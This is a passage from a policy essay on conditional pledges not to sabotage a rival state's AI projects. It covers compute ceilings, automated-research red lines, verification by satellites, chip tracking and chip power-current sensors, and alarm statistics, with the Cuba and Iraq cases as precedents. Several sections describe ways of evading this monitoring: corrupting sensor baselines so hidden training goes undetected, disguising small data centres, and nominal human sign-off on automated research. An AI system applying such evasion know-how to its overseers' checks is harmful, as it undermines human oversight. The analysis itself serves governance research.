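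The middle row is more worrying. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips could cross the main ceiling in less than a week, and A might never find it. A would almost certainly know about a site with 100,000 chips, but B could cross the ceiling there in an afternoon. Satellite pictures would not show what the chips were computing, so monitoring would have to be in place before the run began.

B breaks the agreement when it crosses the ceiling, but a dangerous capability may take much more computation to reach. Training DeepSeek-R1 took more than the ceiling allows, and the model did not give China the power to dominate its rivals. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the 100,000 chips would have to run for 23 days, and if it needed 10²⁷, for almost eight months. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or whether more training alone would be enough to produce such a system.

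A low ceiling gives A time to respond before the danger arrives. But many breaches of it would do no harm in themselves, so B may doubt that A would attack a data center over one.

### Fully automated AI research as a red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would draw the line much closer to the danger. MIRI's essay quotes a post by Hendrycks that gives "fully automated AI research" by thousands of AI systems as an example of a red line. The fear is that each generation of AI would design a better one with little or no human direction. Hendrycks thinks this would probably take months and that a rival could notice and disrupt it. This line has a clear advantage over a compute ceiling because better training methods would not make it obsolete.

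MIRI objects that a rival who waits until such systems are at work has waited until the last possible moment. If progress then went faster than Hendrycks expects, the rival would have no time to stop it. MIRI also expects B to approach the line gradually, as each new model speeds up its researchers a little more. A could not easily show at any single step that B had crossed the line, a problem strategists call "salami slicing". B might also approach the line without meaning to, because a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too.

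The essay also argues that MAIM is circular. A would need access to B's laboratories to know how far automation had gone. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to win that access, but the threat requires a line that A can already monitor. A conditional pledge avoids this problem because A could offer its promise in exchange for the access.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that fully automated research is specific enough to be useful. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. Even so, no one has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. Courts similarly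 enforce laws that depend on words like "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as vague as "AGI" would fail.

The argument for vague limits works better for threats than for promises. Uncertainty about what A will tolerate may well make B cautious, although the power grid example is weak evidence, since a rival could have many other reasons for not attacking the grid. But under a conditional pledge, B also needs to know what it can safely do. The word "reasonable" works in law largely because a court decides what it means, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself.

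The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if drawing the line at automated research turns out to be too late, inspections could support earlier and finer lines. MIRI wants an early line that states can monitor from the start.

Recent figures from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, show how hard this line would be to check. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, but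 it does not work fully alone in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic would be in compliance with a ban on fully automated research. That might not reassure a rival government that had watched the supervised share rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A company could also stay at AL4 indefinitely by having someone approve results that nobody had really read.

The 26% is also Anthropic's own measurement. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how far AI had been involved in each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A foreign government can't see those records or repeat the ratings.

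There is no particular reason to think Anthropic understated or inflated the result. But if a country could lose its protection from attack over a high figure, its companies would have a strong motive to report a low one. Outside checks would help. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. A pledge that limited automated research would need something like this at every major developer in both countries.

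A drafter could also replace the broad ban with a narrower rule about conduct. Field and colleagues cite a statement from Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Inspectors could check for a signed approval before each training run. The signature might be a formality, so the pledge could also cap the computing power AI systems may use for their own experiments. Inspectors at a monitored site have a better chance of measuring computing power than of judging how closely a person supervised the work.

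### Capability tests and deployment

Limits on capabilities directly restrict what governments fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology among its critical capabilities, and the two states could agree on a test and a maximum score for each. But B would learn that a model had exceeded the maximum only after training it. The developer can also make a model more capable after the test by training it further or connecting it to better software tools.

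The tests don't stay useful for long either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that models now take only months to master evaluations that their designers expected to remain hard for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which checks whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was close to the longest that METR's tests could measure.

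Tests are more useful for deciding whether an approved training run should continue. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body could pause a run if it saw worrying abilities emerge. If a pledge worked the same way, a high score would lead to a pause, and A's promise would lapse only if B ignored it. B's developers would then have less reason to make a model look weaker than it is.

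Public deployment seems easier to limit because anyone can see it, but a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research center, finds that companies often use new models in their own AI research before releasing them. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

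A limit on public release alone would therefore miss internal use, which worries rivals most. The pledge should define deployment as any use beyond testing, including use by the developer's own staff. A could see very little of this internal use from outside. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether a country is training a new model than what it is doing with an existing one. This is one reason they want training to stop before dangerous models exist.

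Their draft assumed that existing models could not yet do much to bring superintelligence closer, which was reasonable in August 2025. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, a drafter could not safely assume this at the end of 2026. A pledge written now probably needs to limit how developers use the models they already have, even if inspectors can only check compliance imperfectly.

### How better methods wear down a fixed ceiling

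Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train three years earlier, even if B never exceeded the limit.

After three years at that rate, holding capability steady would require lowering the ceiling to about 3.7 × 10²² and the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to less than one. Governments would then have to start worrying about home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

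The rate is uncertain. A 2024 estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 3,360-fold, which would be 2.25 times a year over ten years. Its experiments also suggest that the gain depends heavily on scale, and may have been only 20-fold for very small models of around 10¹⁶ FLOP. A rate measured on one size of model may therefore be wrong for another, so a drafter should want an estimate for runs close to the ceiling.

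*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests faster progress. It identifies models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The estimate is based on little data, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. At 10 times a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years match one that had needed 10²⁷ at the start, compared with only about 10²⁵ at 2.25 times a year. If the two states relied on different estimates, they could sign the same ceiling while expecting it to allow very different capabilities.

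Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once. After another change like that, a ceiling that had looked safe could be too high within months.

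For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods. If that worked, the ceiling would become less effective more slowly than past trends suggest, since those trends come from a period when researchers could work on whatever they liked. But research is much harder to monitor than a data center, because a few people with a modest number of chips can start work on a new method.

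More and better chips cause a related problem even if methods don't improve. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power continues to grow. The more computing power a country has, the sooner a secret project could catch up with the most advanced models from before the pause, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a pledge needs its first review well within two years. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

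### Who should change the numbers

If A could lower the ceiling by itself, it could put a permitted project in breach overnight and then claim to be free to attack it. But if every reduction needed B's consent, B could refuse and use better methods to advance beyond what the ceiling originally allowed.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the compute ceilings, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it. This allows a quick response to a sudden discovery. But a veto restores the old limit, so a deadlock favors whichever country would gain from a looser one.

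A pledge could reverse this by having the ceiling fall each year unless both states agree otherwise:

> In the first year, State B will not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train any AI system, including the training of any earlier system the new one builds on. Every October the commission will estimate how much training methods have improved over the past year. On January 1 the ceiling will fall in proportion, but by no more than two-thirds in one year unless both states agree to a larger cut. If the commission discovers a sudden improvement, it may lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days while the states negotiate. A reduction does not apply to training that began lawfully under the earlier ceiling and does not make past conduct a breach.

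The ceiling can be cut by at most two-thirds a year, which matches a threefold yearly improvement in methods. This maximum lets B's developers plan ahead and protects them from a commission that would shut them down by lowering the ceiling to almost nothing. In return, A accepts the risk that methods improve faster. If they improved tenfold each year, then after three years of maximum cuts B could lawfully build a system that would have taken 37 times the original ceiling with the methods available at the start. The two states would then have to agree on steeper cuts or rely more heavily on the limits on chips and research.

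## Judging whether the rival is keeping the limits

A ceiling on training protects State A only if A can find out when State B has exceeded it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks, checking that B's declared data centers are doing only what B reports and checking that B has no undeclared ones. Each task needs its own methods, because a sensor on a declared chip can't detect another chip hidden in a tunnel, and a photograph of a large building doesn't show what the machines inside are computing.

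| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Usable today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and power use | Large sites, including new construction | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| Chip tracking | Where newly made chips go | Chips that smugglers have already moved | Partly |
| On-site inspectors | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | What the chips are computing | Yes |
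| Sensors attached to chips | Whether a declared chip is training a model | Undeclared chips | Only in experiments |
| Hardware that reports its own use | How much computation a chip has done, and for what | Older chips and ones that B has tampered with | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that a willing or careless person knows | Small, loyal teams | Yes |
| Espionage | Anything a spy or hacker can reach | Whatever B hides well | Yes, but A may be unable to share the proof |

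### Searching for sites B has not declared

Satellites can photograph the substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment that large data centers need, and infrared cameras can detect the heat the centers give off. People without access to spy satellites can also learn a lot from satellite images. Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits, to estimate the power and computing capacity of the world's largest data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one tool among several for checking compliance with future AI agreements.

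Public tracking is much worse for all but the largest sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers using less than 100 megawatts may go unreported. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so if cooling and other equipment doubled that, 100 megawatts would run about 70,000 chips. Intelligence agencies can do better, but the hidden cluster of 5,000 chips that could cross the specimen ceiling in less than a week would need only about seven megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy use of electricity could disguise a data center, but a much more ordinary factory could hide seven megawatts.

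Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips over searching for data centers. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip when it is made and later check that it is still where its owner said. This would also help detect a developer that splits one training run across several smaller sites. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Five percent of the lower figure would be enough for the 5,000-chip cluster.

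A secret data center also needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would void contract terms, such as non-disclosure clauses, that stop people from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections might persuade an engineer who travels abroad, but a technician at a closed military site would still have to get out of the country to receive asylum.

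Espionage doesn't require B's permission, but it has a mixed record on AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior US officials in January 2025, even though it came from a private company rather than a secret weapons program. B might also plant false information to make its projects look less advanced. Spying could also start a crisis, because B can't easily tell whether a spy in its laboratory is checking on the limits or stealing technology.

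When one of these sources points to a particular building, a challenge inspection can determine whether it contains chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would enter a suspected site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search any vehicle that left. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council must approve every visit by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A pledge should remove that veto, since a state with something to hide would be the most likely to use it.

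### Checking the sites B has declared

Inspectors could start work at declared sites almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart would have them count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training more than running finished models, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside could answer users' questions but couldn't usefully join a larger training run.

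However, slow links would not stop a group of chips from training a model by itself. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 128 chips would pass the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models in 18 days and the 10²⁴ limit for new models in six months. Inspectors would need the groups to be smaller, or some way of telling what each group was doing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check what a rival's chips are doing. A chip draws electric current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program then learned the patterns of permitted work (idling and answering queries) and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work,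 typically within three seconds. Because the program learned only from permitted work, nobody had to guess how the rival might cheat. Kimpson reports that the detection rate of an earlier system, which had learned from examples of cheating, fell to 43% against one unfamiliar disguise.

These are impressive results for one chip running a very small model. The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would give inspectors more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips changing behavior at the same time, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work.

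B could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the program learns from. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong, even after a simple test. Inspectors should probably control the chips while making these recordings.

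Other methods check B's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging a short digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center. The fingerprints don't reveal the data, but B would later have to show that the jobs it declared match them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors then rerun parts of the training from one saved copy to check whether they produce the next. The inspectors would need a computer that both states trusted not to leak the model, but neither would readily trust one the other had built.

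Chips that report their own use would be better still. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rivals could trust it. Each state could build its own monitoring processor for the chip, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10% chance if B had tampered with 100.

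None of this hardware is ready. Scher and colleagues expected that it would take another two to five years from 2025 to develop versions that could withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around built-in and external monitoring devices until much more research is done. They also limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but monitoring a pledge with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require detecting a run that 5,000 chips could finish in under five days.

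### Why deployment is harder to check than training

A large training run needs many chips working together for days or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything that users type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. The method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant group of chips. One unmonitored room of chips could be enough to use a model for forbidden work, even if training a new model up to the ceiling there might take years.

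Such software would also read business plans, medical questions and government documents, so both states would resist it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data center and monitoring it closely. This could work for a model whose weights have never left the data center, but not for the many whose developers have already published them. A drafter should therefore hesitate to make A's promise depend on a deployment limit, because if A had no reliable way to check compliance, it would either miss breaches or suspect ones that hadn't happened.

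### The circular threat in MAIM

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but, as MIRI points out, A needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI considers whether A could instead threaten things it can already find, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. MIRI regards this as unprecedented and thinks states would resist it as blackmail. Even if B gave in, A would have good reason to distrust whatever B chose to show. Such a threat would also defeat the purpose of a pledge, because B's harmless projects would be in danger even while B kept to every limit.

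The other option is MIRI's early limit on large concentrations of chips, which works for the largest sites. But even if B agreed to have no undeclared site above, say, 10,000 chips, A would still need inspectors to find out what happened at the declared sites, and would know little about smaller sites.

A could also make B's refusal of an inspection the trigger for its response. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal a violation in itself. A doesn't have to know what is in a building to know that B kept inspectors out. Under MAIM, A would then have to attack over a refused inspection, and B might doubt that it would. Under a conditional pledge, A only has to let its promise lapse, which is much easier to believe. This breaks the circle for sites that A already suspects, provided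 that B fears sabotage enough to value the promise, but it doesn't help with sites that A has never heard of.

### Cuba, 1962-1970

In October 1962 the United States made a conditional promise not to invade Cuba, but it did not get the inspections it had asked for in return. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction on the island. On October 27 President John F. Kennedy proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the Soviet Union remove the missiles under United Nations supervision and accept safeguards against their return. Once the UN had made arrangements to ensure this, the United States would end its naval blockade and give "assurances against an invasion of Cuba." Khrushchev accepted the next day.

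Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had consulted Fidel Castro, whose country the inspectors would have to enter, and Castro refused to admit them. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, flew to Havana but could not change Castro's mind, and neither could a senior Soviet envoy. Instead, Soviet crews shipping the missiles home uncovered them on deck so that American sailors and pilots could count them, and US aircraft continued to photograph the island. Kennedy lifted the blockade on November 20, after Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw a group of bombers.

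Kennedy did not give Moscow the unqualified guarantee it wanted that the United States would not invade Cuba. He said that Cuba had still not allowed the UN to verify the withdrawal of Soviet weapons, and that there would be peace in the Caribbean if the weapons stayed out under adequate verification and Cuba did not export aggression. In January 1963 the American and Soviet governments told U Thant that they had not resolved every problem, and they did not pursue the matter further. That June Kennedy approved a new program of CIA sabotage in Cuba, which a promise not to invade did not clearly forbid.

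The improvised monitoring worked well for the missiles but badly for smaller weapons. Soviet forces had also brought roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba, which they quietly took home in December. The American public didn't learn about these warheads until some thirty years later.

The promise remained uncertain until August 1970, when a Soviet diplomat asked Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, whether the 1962 understanding still held. Kissinger found no formal agreement in the files, but with Nixon's approval he confirmed that the understanding still held. Within weeks American aircraft photographed what looked like a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. The understanding had never mentioned submarines. After American protests, the Soviet government denied that it was building a base and said it would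 respect the understanding. In January 1971 Nixon stated publicly that servicing nuclear submarines in Cuba would violate the understanding.

The United States never invaded, so the bargain held in practice. But the promise was conditional on UN supervision, which never happened, and a president who wanted to invade could have argued that it had never taken effect. An AI pledge should specify what evidence A will accept if inspectors can't get in. Much can also depend on a state's own monitoring, as it did in this case. The flights over Cuba violated its airspace, and on the day Kennedy made his offer, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 and killed the pilot.

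### Protecting each side's own monitoring

Later treaties protected such monitoring. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. They also promised not to obstruct this monitoring through deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues copy both promises into their draft and note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2010 New START treaty have similar wording.

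Without a rule against interfering with monitoring, B could blind A's satellites while keeping to every limit on AI, and A would have to guess why. The rule makes the interference itself a breach, even if A never learns what B was hiding. It also protects B, since A has less reason to assume the worst about B's data centers if it can see them.

Scher and colleagues include cyber capabilities among the monitoring tools that states must leave alone. For AI this goes too far, because B could hardly agree to leave alone a hacker who might also copy or corrupt its models. The ban should cover sensors that observe from a distance:

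> Neither state will blind, jam, damage or deceive the satellites and other remote sensors that the other uses to check this agreement. Neither will deliberately hide AI sites, their power supply or their heat. Each state may follow its usual building practices, encrypt its data and expel intruders from its networks. If the commission cannot enter a declared site for reasons outside State B's control, State B will switch off the chips there. State A will accept remote measurements of heat and power as proof that the chips are off for up to 60 days, and its promise will remain in force.

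The switch-off is based on the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires states to turn off chips that inspectors can't adequately monitor. Remote sensors may not be able to detect whether a chip is training, but they should be able to detect whether a large site is running at all.

### How much an alarm proves

Any method sensitive enough to catch cheating will sometimes raise an alarm when B has kept to the limits. How seriously A should take an alarm depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and how likely a breach seemed beforehand.

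The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that A sees a 5% chance that B is breaking the limits. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a breach and in 5% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such situations, B would be cheating in 50, and 40 of those would set off an alarm. The other 950 would produce about 48 false alarms. So only 40 of the 88 alarms would be genuine:

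(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

If a second, independent method with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a breach rises steeply:

(0.05 × 0.80²) / (0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.05²) ≈ 93%

If the second method finds nothing, the chance drops to about 15%.

After one alarm, B is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the alarm is a good reason to send inspectors but not to end the promise. Two independent alarms make a much stronger case for ending it, though A would still be wrong about one time in 14.

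The results also depend heavily on how suspicious A was to begin with.

| Chance of a breach beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

An intelligence agency that initially puts the chance of a breach at 20% and a diplomat who puts it at 1% could see the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions. If the pledge required, say, "a 90% probability of a breach", they would argue about those initial estimates instead. The pledge would be better if it specified what kind of evidence is enough.

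The 93% figure holds only if the two methods make mistakes independently, and often they won't. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service while Washington concludes that it is racing for superintelligence. Sales records, satellite images and power readings might all seem to confirm the mistake, because all three would reflect the same harmless project. Several agencies can also rely on one bad informant without realizing it, a problem that contributed to the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Suppose whenever one method gives a false alarm, the other has a 50% chance of giving one too. Two alarms would then imply only a 57% chance of a breach. If the second method just repeated the first, the chance would stay at 46%.

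The alarms must also concern the same site or training run. If A checked 20 innocent sites once each, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm and a 26% chance of two or more. A government that added up alarms from all over the country could convince itself of almost anything. The standard of proof might read:

A finding of breach requires evidence from at least two different kinds of source about the same site or training run. Two sources do not count as different if one relied on the other, both relied on the same informant, or one plausible innocent explanation accounts for both. After a single alarm, the commission may inspect the site within 24 hours.

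B could try to prevent a second alarm by refusing the inspection. A refusal is evidence of a breach, but weaker evidence than a sensor reading, because an innocent state may also want to keep foreigners out of a military building. If a cheating state would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 30%, a refusal after one alarm would raise the chance of a breach from 46% to about 72%. The pledge should therefore count refusal as a breach of the duty to admit inspectors, but not as proof that B has exceeded the training ceiling.

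## Deciding who may declare a breach

After inspectors gather evidence, someone must decide whether State B has broken the limits. The specimen pledge assigns this decision to a joint commission of the two states. State A could instead decide for itself, or both states could leave the decision to an independent technical body or the UN Security Council.

| Judge | How fast it can act | Who can block it | How a state can abuse it |
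| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A alone | Within hours | Nobody outside A | A can declare a breach because it already wants to attack |
| Joint commission | Days to years | Either state | B can stall while it trains; A can refuse to clear B |
| Independent technical body | Days to months | B, by refusing entry; either state, by blocking appointments | Spies can use inspectors as cover; governments can put pressure on its head |
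| UN Security Council | Hours, or never | Any of its five permanent members | A permanent member can shield itself; A can claim an old resolution as authority for a new attack |

If the text names no judge, A decides by default whether there has been a breach. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can suspend or end a two-party treaty after a "material breach" by the other side, which mainly means violating something essential to the treaty's purpose. The state has to give notice and try to settle any objection peacefully, but it doesn't need a ruling in its favor first.

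### State A as its own judge

The United States already makes a conditional promise to most of the world and judges compliance itself. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, declared that the country "will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against" states without such weapons that are party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations." This condition replaced the main exception in the 1995 version of the promise, which concerned states that attacked alongside a nuclear power. The reviews of 2018 and 2022 kept the compliance condition.

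None of these reviews names anyone to decide whether a state is complying, so the decision falls to the US government and ultimately to the president. The State Department publishes a yearly report on which countries are keeping their arms control agreements, but the promise doesn't depend on it. A country the report criticized could not be sure whether it had lost its protection or how to regain it.

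The Obama administration defended the condition as a reward for joining the treaty and obeying it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that for countries that broke the rules, naming Iran and North Korea, "all options are on the table." Critics attacked the promise from both sides. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long wanted a binding treaty without such conditions. China already promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state, so nobody has to judge whether that state has broken the rules. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer thought the promise far too generous and ridiculed the idea that a country could attack Americans with nerve gas and still be safe from nuclear retaliation because its nuclear inspections were up to date.

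There is little evidence that any state changed its nuclear program because of this assurance, so the defenders' argument rests mostly on hope. The vagueness about who judges compliance may also have done little harm, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and a president would need far more than a finding of non-compliance to use one. Governments face no similar taboo against sabotage. They hack one another constantly, and a president could approve an attack on a training run without expecting the public to hear of it. An AI pledge would therefore have to be the main restraint on A, and if A alone judged whether its rival had complied, A could end the pledge whenever it liked.

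Some officials might still insist that their own government decide whether a breach has occurred. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, who said in September 2026 that nobody could verify whether China honored an AI commitment: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Sacks was arguing against any deal, but a government that agreed with him and signed one anyway would be very unlikely to let foreigners decide when its promise ended.

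### Iraq, 1991-2003

The dispute over Iraq's weapons shows what can happen when peace depends on compliance with a text that doesn't clearly say who may declare a breach. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive the Iraqis out and restore peace in the area. A US-led coalition drove them out in early 1991. That April, in Resolution 687, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire, which took effect once Iraq accepted them. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, any missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, and its nuclear weapons program, all under international supervision. The Council said it would take "such further steps as may be required" to carry out the resolution, but it didn't say whether a violation would end the ceasefire.

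Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. In December 1998, after another critical report, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for using force against a state that breaks an agreement. It is a poor example of successful enforcement, because Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years and the world knew less about its weapons than before.

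In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted 15-0 for Resolution 1441. It found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach of its obligations" and gave it "a final opportunity to comply." False statements together with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, which the Council would meet to consider. The resolution also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences." All 15 members could vote for it because it left open whether a country could use force without another Council decision. The US ambassador said the text contained no hidden triggers for war but would not stop a country from enforcing UN resolutions if the Council failed to act. France, Russia and China declared that it gave no automatic authority to use force.

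Inspectors returned that month. In early 2003 they established that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly beyond 150 kilometers, and Iraq began destroying its stock under their supervision. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, complained that Iraq's accounts were incomplete and said on March 7 that the remaining work would take months. The IAEA reported the same day that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program, and that documents American officials had given it about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

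The United States, Britain and Spain asked the Council for a second resolution, but abandoned the effort on March 17 when they could not find the votes. Washington and London then argued that they didn't need one, because Resolution 687 had only suspended the authority to use force given in 1990, and Iraq's material breach had revived it. Opponents replied that the Council had made the ceasefire and only the Council could end it, so a country could not use an authorization to free Kuwait to overthrow the Iraqi government twelve years later. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called the war illegal.

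Peter Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had been unsure himself. On March 7 he privately advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that there was a "reasonable case" for revival, but that a second resolution would be the safest course and a court might well disagree with him. He also wanted strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. A week later his office asked Blair's office to confirm that Iraq had failed to do so, and Blair's office replied that it was the prime minister's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had committed further breaches. The official British inquiry into the war, which reported in 2016, could not establish exactly what Blair had based this view on. Britain's judgment was supposed to rest on the work of international inspectors, but it rested on a letter from the office of a leader who was already preparing to invade.

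The invasion began on March 20, 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of his programs once sanctions ended. Because he had destroyed the weapons secretly, without inspectors or proper records, he could not prove that they were gone.

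Iraq had broken its obligations on missile range and honest accounting, but not the ones that mattered most. "Material breach" covered both small and large violations, and the inspectors who could tell them apart had no say in the response. An AI pledge could lead to the same problem. A commission might correctly find that B trained a model with 10 percent more computation than the ceiling allows, and A might then treat that finding as permission to destroy B's largest data centers. The pledge should state that a finding of breach doesn't authorize force.

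### Why the Security Council can't judge the largest rivals

The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. But each permanent member can veto any substantive decision, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had breached an AI pledge. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule doesn't apply to enforcement decisions, and states have largely ignored it.

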